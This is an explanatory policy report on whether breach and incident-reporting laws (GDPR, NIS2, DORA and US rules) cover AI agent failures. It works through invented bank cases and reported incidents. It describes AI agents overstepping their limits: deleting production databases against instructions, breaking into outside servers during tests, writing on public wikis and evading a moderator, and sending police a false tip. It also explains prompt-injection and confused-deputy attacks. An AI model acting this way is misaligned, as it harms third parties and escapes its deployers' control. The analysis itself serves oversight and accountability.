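# AI agent failures that data breach, cyber and prudential reporting rules do not catch

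## What makes an event reportable, and how do AI agents strain the rules?

A notification duty is a legal duty to tell a regulator about a defined kind of event, usually within a set time. Banks, power companies, cloud services and almost every organisation that holds personal data live under at least one. The duties exist because a regulator cannot watch the inside of a firm, and would otherwise learn of trouble late or from the press. For financial authorities, incident reports are one of the main ways to keep sight of disruptions at the firms they supervise, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025). (The Board coordinates those authorities internationally.)

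Legislators wrote the best-known of these duties before companies began to hand work to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools, accounts or other software. An agent can pay the wrong party, follow instructions that a stranger hid in a document, copy files to the wrong place or act on somebody else's website. It is unclear whether the existing duties apply to such events. Many definitions of a reportable event include accidents as well as attacks, but many also assume that something malfunctioned or that somebody gained unauthorised access.

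### The five parts of a duty

A notification rule has to specify who must report, what kind of event creates the duty (the trigger), how serious the event must be (the severity threshold), when the time limit starts, and which body receives the report. An event can go unreported because of any of these elements. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar four-part test that adds the penalty for failing to report.

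The EU's data protection and cybersecurity reporting duties mostly fall on an agent's deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own business. The provider, which develops and supplies the AI model or system, must report only if it also holds one of the regulated roles. Article 33 of the EU's data protection law, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, places the duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, only has to tell the controller. The EU's general cybersecurity law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, covers medium-sized and larger organisations in listed sectors, plus some others of any size, such as domain name registries. Where a sector has its own law with equivalent requirements, that law applies instead.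 For banks, it is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA.

The trigger under the GDPR is a personal data breach, meaning a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to it. UK law uses the same definition. Under NIS2, the starting point is an "incident", an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of the services that network and information systems offer. The two definitions overlap a good deal, but the GDPR requires a failure of security, while NIS2 requires a compromise of data, systems or services.

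Without a severity threshold, either trigger would produce more reports than the regulator could handle. The GDPR's threshold is low. The controller must report a breach unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. NIS2 requires an incident to be "significant". Article 23, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, defines this as an incident that has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to other people.

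Some rules set numerical thresholds. Under an EU payments scheme described in the Financial Stability Board's *Recommendations to Achieve Greater Convergence in Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), an incident was major if it met one criterion at a higher level or three at a lower level. For customers affected, the higher level was more than 50,000 people or 25% of the customer base, and the lower level was more than 5,000 or 10%. DORA has since replaced this scheme for banks. Hong Kong's monetary authority prefers judgement and examples. It generally expects banks to report any attack on their wholesale payment instructions, whether or not it succeeds. In the United States, Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023) found that thresholds ranged from "substantial loss" to "disruption", and that some rules required a report when harm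 was only possible.

Reporting deadlines differ both in length and in what starts them. The GDPR allows 72 hours from the moment the controller becomes aware of the breach. The controller cannot wait for its investigation to finish, as the law firm HSF Kramer points out in *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026). NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours of awareness, a notification within 72 hours of awareness, and a final report within a month of that notification. US banks get 36 hours, which start only when the bank determines that a notifiable incident has occurred. Across US federal rules, deadlines range from one hour to 60 days, according to *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*, an alert from the law firm Wiley on a 2023 Department of Homeland Security report.

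If nobody notices an event, none of these reporting deadlines starts to run. The Financial Stability Board warned in 2023 that detection can come long after an incident, and that the extent of the damage may not be obvious if no service goes down. The warning was about ordinary cyber incidents, but it applies fairly well to agents too.

The last part is the recipient. A GDPR report goes to a data protection authority, a NIS2 report to a national incident response team or another competent authority, and a US bank's report to its primary federal regulator. One event can require reports to many bodies. In a Financial Stability Board example, a global bank operating in Europe and the United States had 72 hours in which it had to speak to five or more authorities, write 7 to 13 reports, complete 12 to 14 forms and fill in 5 to 9 online portals. Agents will not make this simpler. DRCF's *The Future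 of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper by four UK regulators, gives the example of a retail assistant that could concern the data protection, communications, financial and competition authorities at once.

### What the older duties look for

Three families of duty predate the AI-specific laws, and each grew up around its own kind of trouble.

Data protection duties apply when personal records are exposed, lost or altered. They concern harm to the people in the records, so they can apply even when a firm's systems are running perfectly.

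Cybersecurity reporting duties apply to compromised networks and services. *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* sets out the model definition that the Department of Homeland Security proposed in 2023. It covers a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in a network, a disruption to business operations, the exposure of many people's private information, and possible disruption to other critical infrastructure. All of these except the exposure of private information involve harm to a network or a business.

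Financial supervision includes prudential duties, which concern whether a firm is sound, and operational duties, which concern whether it can keep serving its customers when something fails. According to the European Union's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, DORA requires financial firms to withstand, respond to and recover from disruptions or threats in their information and communication technology (ICT). The law's recitals express concern about contagion, in which trouble spreads from one firm to the next, and this concern shapes the trigger for reporting. Springlex's *Reporting of major ICT-related incidents and voluntary notification of significant cyber threats* defines a major incident as one with a high adverse impact on the systems that support a firm's critical or important functions.

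Finance also has a much broader definition of an incident. The Financial Stability Board defines an operational incident as any event in a firm's people, processes, information, systems, facilities or outside dependencies that harms the firm and calls for response and recovery. An agent paying an invoice twice fits this definition. But the Board adds that firms must report only a subset of these incidents, which varies by authority. In finance, the severity threshold is therefore likely to exclude more agent errors than the definition does.

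### What an agent is, and whose authority it uses

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, defines an agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal (*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, 2026). A language model processes the goal and the information available so far, then selects an action, such as a database query, an email or a payment. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, usually as text. The model uses that result to select the next action, and the loop repeats until the model classifies the goal as met or stops without meeting it. An error by an agent can therefore lead to a wrong action, whereas a chatbot's error produces a wrong answer. For example, a payments agent that misreads a slow payment confirmation may pay the supplier again.

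To act for a person or firm, an AI agent needs delegated authority, meaning the credentials and permissions they give it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes two arrangements. The agent may work under a particular user's identity, with that person's access, or it may have its own identity with separate permissions. In both cases, an ordinary access check establishes whether the account may perform an action, but not whether the action makes sense.

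Firms often give AI agents too many permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on can then use the agent to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little authority misuses a trusted party that has more. The audit logs look legitimate because they record a trusted account taking permitted actions, which delays detection.

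Prompt injection is another route to the same result, and it does not require the attacker to compromise a tool or steal a password. The attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. A language model receives both its instructions and the content it reads as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Anyone who can get an email, a web page or a document in front of the agent can therefore try to steer it, and as Pustozerova and colleagues note, they need no direct control over the agent to do so. An action the agent takes as a result is an injected action. The agent already has access to the bank, so the attacker never logs in.

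Many failures involve no attacker. The DRCF paper mentions an agent that manages an inbox and inadvertently shares confidential emails. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require reboots. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed events, treats agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority. This is awkward for reporting law because a customer's money can end up in the wrong place even when each component works as its maker intended.

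### Harm with valid access on working systems

Many reporting triggers require an intruder, an outage or exposed records, and an agent can do damage without any of these. Schwab and colleagues write that when countries route AI incidents through existing channels, each channel "inherits the trigger it was built for", so an AI incident with no data breach, outage or suspicious transaction may not create a duty to report, however severe its consequences.

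In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. In a note written afterwards, the law firm HSF Kramer concluded that the victim's breach notification duties were unchanged. The GDPR's definition of a breach expressly includes accidents and has never required a human perpetrator, and NIS2 applies whether a human or an AI drives the attack.

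The reply answers the worry that the law has no place for incidents caused by a machine, but it helps less with the harder cases, in which the agent was authorised to be in the system. The July event was, from Hugging Face's side, an ordinary intrusion in which something with no right to be in its systems got in and collected passwords and access keys. But if a bank gives an agent access to customer records and the agent sends a copy to the wrong place, it is unclear whether that is a "breach of security". It is also unclear whether a payment system's integrity has been compromised when it carries out a valid instruction from an account entitled to give it. Lawyers could reasonably differ on both questions, and the answers may vary between data protection, cybersecurity and banking rules.

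### Four cases at one bank

This report applies these questions to four invented cases. In each, the deployer is the same bank, which has 400,000 customers. The cases don't specify the bank's country, so the same facts can be tested against the rules of different jurisdictions.

In **Case A**, the bank's payments agent sends 40 duplicate payments over three days, totaling 90,000 euros. It uses valid credentials, and the payment system works throughout. This is clearly an operational error, but the average duplicate is only 2,250 euros and the total is under 23 cents per customer, so whether the bank must report it depends mainly on the severity threshold.

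In **case B**, hidden text in an email makes an agent change a customer's payout account, the account to which the bank sends that customer's money. Staff reverse the change before any money moves. This is an injected action with an attacker behind it. NIS2 separates an incident, which compromises data or services, from a near miss, which could have done so but did not. Case B could be classified as a near miss because no money moved, or as an incident because the customer's record was altered, even though staff reversed the change.

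**Case C.** An agent copies 3,000 customer records to an approved workspace that too many people can open. This is silent data movement, in which an agent copies or sends data somewhere it should not go, with no alarm, outage or visible intruder. The bank may take weeks to find out, and a reporting deadline that runs from awareness does not start until it does. It must then estimate the risk to 3,000 people without knowing whether anyone unauthorised saw the records.

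In **case D**, a bank's agent submits false forms on an outside organisation's website. This is an outward action, meaning one on systems that belong to someone other than the agent's deployer or provider. The bank loses no data, money or service. The outside organisation has the false forms but may not know that a bank's agent sent them. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that conventional security reporting assumes that a malicious actor exploits a weakness in a system and that the system's operator suffers the harm. In case D, the agent's operator is the source of the harm, and the organisation that suffered it may not know there is anything to report.

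## What have agents done, and how did it come to light?

Companies and researchers disclosed many agent failures in 2025 and 2026. Several resemble case D, in which an agent submits false forms on an outsider's website. Others involve deleted databases, break-ins and a demonstrated data leak. How soon anyone noticed a failure seems to have depended mostly on whether someone lost something they were using. When one company's database was deleted, its head said so publicly the next day, but nobody noticed a false tip to a police force for about ten weeks.

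### Deleted databases

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database, the one a business runs on. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody should change the software, and despite repeated instructions not to make changes. *The Agent Incident Registry* treats this as real data loss with no attacker involved. The agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but it was working on a coding task the user had given it.

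On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The agent, running in the code editor Cursor on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, and the database was gone about nine seconds later. The backups on Railway became inaccessible at the same moment, and the newest copy held elsewhere was roughly three months old. PocketOS's chief executive announced the loss on X the following afternoon.

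The fullest reconstruction is in *9 seconds*, for which mhsu2112, a blogger and former financial regulator, drafted an accident report with the help of two AI models. It draws only on public posts and technical documentation, so its findings are provisional. Its main finding is that the agent used a valid credential with far more power than the task needed, and that a person holding the same credential could have done the same damage. PocketOS regarded the agent as a development assistant confined to test systems, but the credential also gave it access to live ones. Online commentators blamed PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway in turn. A reporting duty has to fall on somebody, and here four companies had each contributed to the failure.

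### A data leak that researchers demonstrated

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a user's emails to answer questions. In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Copilot send data to an outsider, a flaw that became known as EchoLeak. The user did not have to click on the email, but did have to be using Copilot at the time of the leak.

EchoLeak combines features of cases B and C, since a prompt injection causes data to move silently. The paper describing it has "real-world" in its title, but the registry classes the event as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. That seems right, but the lack of documented harm is weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be for a deleted database, because someone whose data leaks through a trusted assistant may never find out.

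### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 an intruder got into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced on 16 July that it had contained it. The intruder had collected passwords and access keys, reached a limited set of internal datasets, and spread through several systems over a weekend. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

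Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. According to HSF Kramer, the company could see that the intruder was using an automated agent framework but could not identify the model behind it. Its investigators sent the intruder's commands to leading commercial AI services for analysis, but the services' safety filters blocked the requests, so the investigators used an openly downloadable model on the company's own servers.

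Five days after the first announcement, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. They had been taking an internal test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some safety filters for it. OpenAI says it learned of the problem only from Hugging Face's disclosure, when the victim and law enforcement already knew.

Anthropic found its own cases by searching its records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

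Anthropic found three of the four cases by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what the models did, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, staff gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, came across relevant transcripts that the scan had missed and found a break-in from January, about seven months earlier. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no further case as severe. That result is reassuring, but Anthropic had already missed one break-in and was relying largely on its own model to look for others. The company notified all the affected parties.

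In another test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Institute spotted these actions itself and published its report on 4 August 2026.

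### Agents writing on public wikis

Agents also appear to have overstepped their limits in work more routine than hacking tests. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents with ordinary web research tasks filled an old German developers' wiki, DseWiki, with messages to one another, although they were apparently meant only to read the internet, not write to it. They traded answers to their assigned questions, and when a moderator began deleting pages, some agents made backup copies.

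Four outside researchers found that AI agents linked to OpenAI had used a wiki to communicate and collaborate, and published their findings on 4 September. They counted about 18,000 posts, most of them on DseWiki, according to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026). The researchers worked only from what the agents had left in public. They inferred the link to OpenAI from the names the agents chose and from visits by internet addresses associated with the company, among other evidence. OpenAI later confirmed the link.

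Accounts differ on when the agents' edits to a German wiki were discovered. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the edits as undetected until late August. But according to the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, by the software developer Willison (2026), a moderator noticed and cleaned up the first batch on 2 June. The moderator took the edits for spam. Two weeks later the agents made around 13,000 edits in one week, and on 22 June they stopped almost completely.

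When OpenAI learned of the activity is disputed. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that the company knew before its agents broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI addresses visited the wiki just before the activity stopped. This evidence is circumstantial on its own, but it fits what unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters. They said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story. The company denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, did not say when it had learned of the activity, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events.

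The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not give the date. Nolan also reports that, according to US Representative Pat Ryan, OpenAI refused to answer when he and a colleague asked after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases.

The publicity led other site owners to check. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced the results of its own investigation, which Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Foundation Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) summarises. The foundation had found unapproved edits and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and it believed that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Heavy automated traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. The public explanation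 for the outage came about five months later and was tentative. The cause of an outage can be harder to notice than the outage itself, because it can look like any other surge of traffic.

### False forms on government websites

The closest match to case D occurred in an Anthropic test in which a model was asked to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model went to the live State Department website and submitted the real form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) counts 20 incomplete visa applications. One was submitted in May and the other 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The State Department had processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported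 the episode to the government.

On 18 July 2026, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was running an automated test in which it invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about the murder, it used the tip form to claim it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms, and a bank's written limits on an agent could easily leave a similar gap.

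The police received the false tip through a public website, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) names as PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. The tip was marked as spam, and the police did not investigate it. By Hoefer's account, Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The department called the delay "unacceptable", and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes its complaint that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". The department had the evidence from the first day, but it had no reason to think that one more bad tip had come from an AI company's test.

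Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with cases in which Claude exploited a flaw on an outside server and reached data that normally required a fee or an access token. It briefed the White House, notified each government agency involved and described the real-world impact as minimal. Most of the cases came from a transcript review that began in July, but Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the operator of a link-shortening service had contacted the company directly. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring works.

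Most of these outward actions happened while AI companies were testing or training models. In those cases, the provider ran the agent itself and kept searchable transcripts. A bank that rents an agent from a provider may keep less detailed records and have fewer people who know what to look for, so ten weeks could be an underestimate of how long case D would take to come to light.

### What the Agent Incident Registry contains

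Individual stories can't establish which kinds of failure are common. *The Agent Incident Registry* is the most systematic collection of agent incidents. Its authors work for a company that sells agent-security products, and they declare this conflict of interest. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 up to 5 September 2026, so Anthropic's October report came too late to be included.

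Each event in the registry needed a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation supporting it. The team set aside 52 leads that did not meet this requirement. For each record, a curator coded who or what acted, how the event became public and whether a real party suffered a consequence. A second person checked every record but could see the curator's labels, so the team reports no measure of how often two people working independently would have agreed.

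| How the event became public | Records | With real harm | Share with real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| **All records** | **487** | **184** | **38%** |

Nearly all the accidents in these figures caused harm and hardly any of the security flaws did, but that mostly reflects why each event became public. A failure with no adversary usually gets attention because something has already gone wrong, as at Replit. In a responsible disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw so that the company can fix it, ideally before anyone exploits it. The two exceptions among the 199 were a case in which Copilot returned private code and working credentials, and one in which somebody used an exposed credential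 to publish an unauthorised software package.

The registry covers physical machines as well as software. Judging from its detailed counts, 44 of the 92 failures with no adversary involve machines that do not use generative AI. In another 10, the system did not itself take the harmful action. That leaves 38 cases in which a generative AI agent acted without an attacker involved, and 34 of them did real harm. These 38 are the most relevant to a bank's agent. Common safety tests can miss failures like these. For example, all 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent are attacks through hidden instructions.

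None of the events described above resembles Case A, the duplicate payments. The registry doesn't show how common such payments are, because its sources contain too little information on financial losses to analyse. A firm that pays a supplier twice can often ask for the money back, and has little reason to publicise the mistake. I expect public collections to undercount mistakes of this sort more than almost any other.

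### Why these records cannot give a failure rate

The registry cannot show how often agents fail, because it records only some of their failures and not the number of occasions on which they could have failed. Nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out between 2022 and 2026, or how many of their failures stayed private. If companies made public one harmful failure in ten, the 34 cases above would represent 340 failures, but if they made public one in a thousand, the total would be 34,000. The registry provides no basis for choosing between these figures. NASA similarly warns that reports to its voluntary aviation reporting system cannot be used to estimate how often something happens.

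Nearly a quarter of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted come from one security researcher's website. Excluding the ten largest sources raises the share of those records with real harm from 24% to 40%, so the share depends on which sources are included. A campaign with thousands of victims and a single deleted database each count as one record. The team searched in English, and companies seldom publicise cases where a safeguard worked.

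Comparing records within the registry also can't show whether more autonomous agents are more dangerous, though they may well be. Real harm appears in 54% of the records involving fully autonomous agents and in only 8% of those involving assistants. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are flaws or demonstrations that researchers reported, and such records almost never involve harm.

The UK AI Security Institute counted every run in its test, so its results do give a rate of 9 out of 43, or 21%. That rate is for one model attempting a hacking exercise with its cyber safeguards off, and it would be a mistake to apply it to an agent paying invoices. Anthropic could use the transcripts it holds to calculate rates for less serious misbehaviour in its own tests, but its October report, as Rijo observes, gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed.

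## When is an agent's handling of personal data a notifiable breach?

Case B, the altered payout account, and case C, the 3,000 records in a workspace with overly broad access, both involve customers' personal data. Under EU and UK law, the bank must decide whether each event is a personal data breach and, if so, whether it is risky enough to report. The definition covers more agent errors than it first appears to, but many of them fall below the risk threshold for reporting.

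### The definition, word by word

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a kind of "breach of security", but the GDPR does not explain that phrase. Article 32 requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, so a breach of security most naturally means that one of those measures failed or that somebody got around it. The organisation need not be at fault. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that unauthorised access to data does not by itself prove that the security measures were inadequate.

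The security failure must also have affected personal data. If a bank discovers that an agent's password was easy to guess but nobody guessed it, the bank should fix the weakness, but it does not have a breach to report.

The listed outcomes are destruction, loss, alteration, disclosure and access. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) divides breaches into failures of confidentiality (somebody sees data they should not), integrity (data changes when it should not) and availability (data disappears or becomes unreachable). The deletion of PocketOS's database would be a breach of availability if the GDPR applied and the database held customers' details.

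The definition of a breach applies "accidental or unlawful" to destruction, loss and alteration, but "unauthorised" to disclosure and access. On a strict reading, an accidental disclosure would count only if it was also unauthorised. The EDPB reads the definition more broadly and treats accidental disclosure or access as a breach of confidentiality. This supports treating case C as a breach, even though the agent had permission to handle customer records and nobody chose to expose them.

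### When the agent had valid access

HSF Kramer argues that the definition of a personal data breach covers accidents and needs no human attacker, which seems right. But the bank still has to find that there was a breach of security before it has to report.

In case C, the bank's lawyers could argue that no security measure failed. The agent logged in with its own credentials, read records it had permission to read, and put them in a workspace the bank had approved.

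The EDPB's guidance makes this hard to defend. Under a footnote in its 2023 guidelines, security incidents include internal processing that breaches security principles, as well as attacks from outside. The EDPB (2021) had earlier published 18 invented breaches and assessed each one. (Practical Privacy's *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* calls them representative of real ones.) In one, an employee who is about to leave a company copies clients' contact details from its database and later uses them to win clients for a new business. The employee had a valid login, but was allowed to use it only for the job. The EDPB treats the copying as a breach of confidentiality that the company must report to the authority.

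An agent's permission to read customer records presumably likewise covers only its tasks. The UK regulator's guidance also gives this view some support, because its examples of breaches include sending personal data to the wrong recipient, altering data without permission, and accidental acts by the organisation itself.

The comparison is limited because the departing employee took the data for someone other than the company. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, regards an AI agent as a technical means by which its deployer processes data, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. If so, an agent that opens a file it did not need is not an unauthorised reader, because in law the bank itself has read the file. A breach of confidentiality requires another person or organisation to gain access, so case C depends on who could open the workspace. If everyone with access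 was already entitled to see the 3,000 records, the agent made an unnecessary copy but there was no breach. If some of them were not, the bank's access controls failed, even though the agent never bypassed them.

It may also matter whether anyone opened the copy. The EDPB requires a report when an organisation loses a USB stick with unencrypted personal data, even if nobody can tell whether a stranger read it, because the organisation has at least lost the data. That reasoning doesn't apply to case C, because the original records are still in place. If the access logs show that no unauthorised person opened the copy, the bank can argue that it exposed the records without disclosing them. A bank without such logs would be wise to treat the event as a breach.

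Case B is easier to classify. A payout account number linked to a named customer is personal data, and an outsider caused it to change. The bank's safeguards, which should let only the customer redirect payments, did not stop this. The change is an unlawful alteration and may also trigger cybersecurity duties. In a similar example from the EDPB, a caller impersonates a telecoms customer and persuades a call-centre worker to change the email address that receives the customer's bills. The worker was authorised to edit the record, as the bank's agent was. In the EDPB's view, the company must tell both the authority and the customer.

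### Unlawful or harmful, but not a breach

Much of what the GDPR forbids has nothing to do with security. Suppose a bank's agent uses information from customers' mortgage applications to decide who should receive insurance offers. The GDPR generally bars organisations from using data in ways incompatible with the purpose they collected it for, so this could be unlawful and lead to a fine. But if the data stays where it was, unchanged, and only the usual staff can see it, there is no breach of security and no duty to notify.

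Agents probably make this sort of misuse more common. The AEPD warns of "purpose drift", in which one agent serves several activities and carries data between them in its memory. According to Inside Privacy, the AEPD wants organisations to keep the memory for each activity separate and to set rules on what an agent may store, why, and for how long. An organisation that ignores this advice may break the law repeatedly without having a breach to report.

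The EDPB's guidelines slightly blur the distinction between a personal data breach and other GDPR violations, because under "unauthorised or unlawful processing" they include any other form of processing that violates the GDPR. Read literally, this would turn every violation into a personal data breach and make the words "breach of security" in Article 4(12) redundant. It is safer to treat unlawful processing as a breach only when a security failure leads to one of the outcomes listed in that article.

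Cases A and D usually fall outside the definition. The 40 duplicate payments in case A go to payees who already have the bank's payment details, so nobody learns anything new about a customer. The bank's records are also accurate, although they show payments it should not have made. If the details on the false forms in case D are invented, the bank has disclosed no personal data, and the outside website has accepted a form that anyone could have sent. However, a payment to a stranger with a customer's name in the reference line would be a disclosure, and so would a form filled in with a real customer's details.

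### The risk test and the 72 hours

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the bank does not have to report a breach to the data protection authority if it is unlikely to put people at risk. If a breach is likely to create a high risk, Article 34 generally requires the bank to tell the affected people as well. The bank must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it does not report, and the authority can inspect that record.

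The EDPB asks organisations to consider how sensitive the data is, how many people it concerns, how easily someone could identify them, and how bad the consequences might be. The recipient also matters. In one of the EDPB's examples, a faulty spreadsheet lets a human insurance agent see details of about two dozen customers who are not the agent's own. The agent has a duty of professional secrecy, tells the company at once and confirms in writing that the data has been deleted. The EDPB considers this a breach, but one that does not need to be reported.

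In case C, the bank could make a similar argument if only bank staff with a duty of confidentiality could open the workspace and the logs show that two of them did. Its argument would be weaker than the insurance company's, because 3,000 is far more than two dozen and bank records can be useful to fraudsters. If outside contractors could open the workspace, or if there are no logs, the bank should report. The legal test favours reporting when the facts are unclear, because the exception applies only when a risk is unlikely.

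The best argument against reporting case B is that staff reversed the change before any money moved. The EDPB accepts that quick repair can remove the risk. It sees no need for a report when ransomware hits a small manufacturer that restores its data from a backup within hours, provided the attacker could not read the data. The telecoms company, by contrast, sent bills to the impostor until the real customer asked where they were. A bank that can show that the agent sent nothing back to the attacker, and that no other accounts changed, could reasonably record case B without reporting it. It would need to check both points first, because an email that worked on one customer's account may have worked on others.

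The 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. The EDPB considers it aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data, and allows a short investigation beforehand to find out whether there was a breach. So if a monitoring tool flags the workspace on Monday and staff confirm on Wednesday that outsiders could open it, the 72 hours start on Wednesday, however long the records had been there. The bank can report what it knows within the 72 hours and send the rest later.

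Freshfields' *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* notes that, in the AEPD's view, a company that supplies a whole agent system as a service will typically be a processor. The processor must tell the bank about a breach without undue delay, and the EDPB normally treats the bank as aware of the breach from the moment the processor does so.

### Leaks that build up slowly

The AEPD published 71 pages of guidance in February 2026, and Freshfields knows of no other European authority with guidance on agents as detailed. One threat it lists is the "shadow leak", the silent, gradual exposure of sensitive information through interactions that look legitimate. For example, a customer-service agent might answer a caller's questions about a client over six weeks, revealing the client's employer in one conversation and a travel date in another. No single answer would alarm anyone, but together they could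 tell the caller enough to impersonate the client.

A breach under the GDPR can happen gradually, through a series of small disclosures, but the risk test is then harder to apply. A bank that assesses each of the agent's answers separately might correctly conclude every time that the risk is low, and never report anything. It makes more sense to assess the disclosures together once the bank can see the pattern, because the harm to the client comes from the combination.

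Several of the threats the AEPD describes do not depend on a technical flaw. They exploit the agent's normal work of following instructions, retrieving information and acting, which could revive the argument that no security measure failed. The AEPD's "rule of 2" is a useful answer. Under this rule, an agent without human oversight should combine at most two of these: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive data, and acting autonomously. The agent in case B combines all three, because it reads emails from strangers, has access to customer records and changes payout accounts on its own. A bank that ignored published advice of this kind would struggle to argue that its security worked. However, the guidance comes from one national authority, and others could take a different view.

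### The same cases under other countries' laws

Breach laws outside Europe list different outcomes and set different thresholds. This table gives the likely result for a bank under each law except HIPAA, the US health privacy law. HIPAA would rarely apply to a bank, so its row covers the same events at a hospital.

| Law | What must happen to the data | When the regulator must hear | Case B | Case C |
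|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR | A breach of security leads to destruction, loss, alteration, disclosure or access | Unless risk is unlikely | A breach, but perhaps not reportable after a quick reversal | Reportable unless only trusted staff could look |
| Australia's Privacy Act | Unauthorised access or disclosure, or loss | If serious harm is likely | Outside the definition | Reportable only if serious harm is likely |
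| California's breach law | Unauthorised acquisition of listed types of data | If more than 500 Californians must receive a notice | Outside the definition | Reportable if an unauthorised person probably obtained listed data |
| HIPAA | Acquisition, access, use or disclosure that the privacy rules do not permit | Unless there is a low probability of compromise or an exception applies | Unclear | Probably reportable if outsiders could look |
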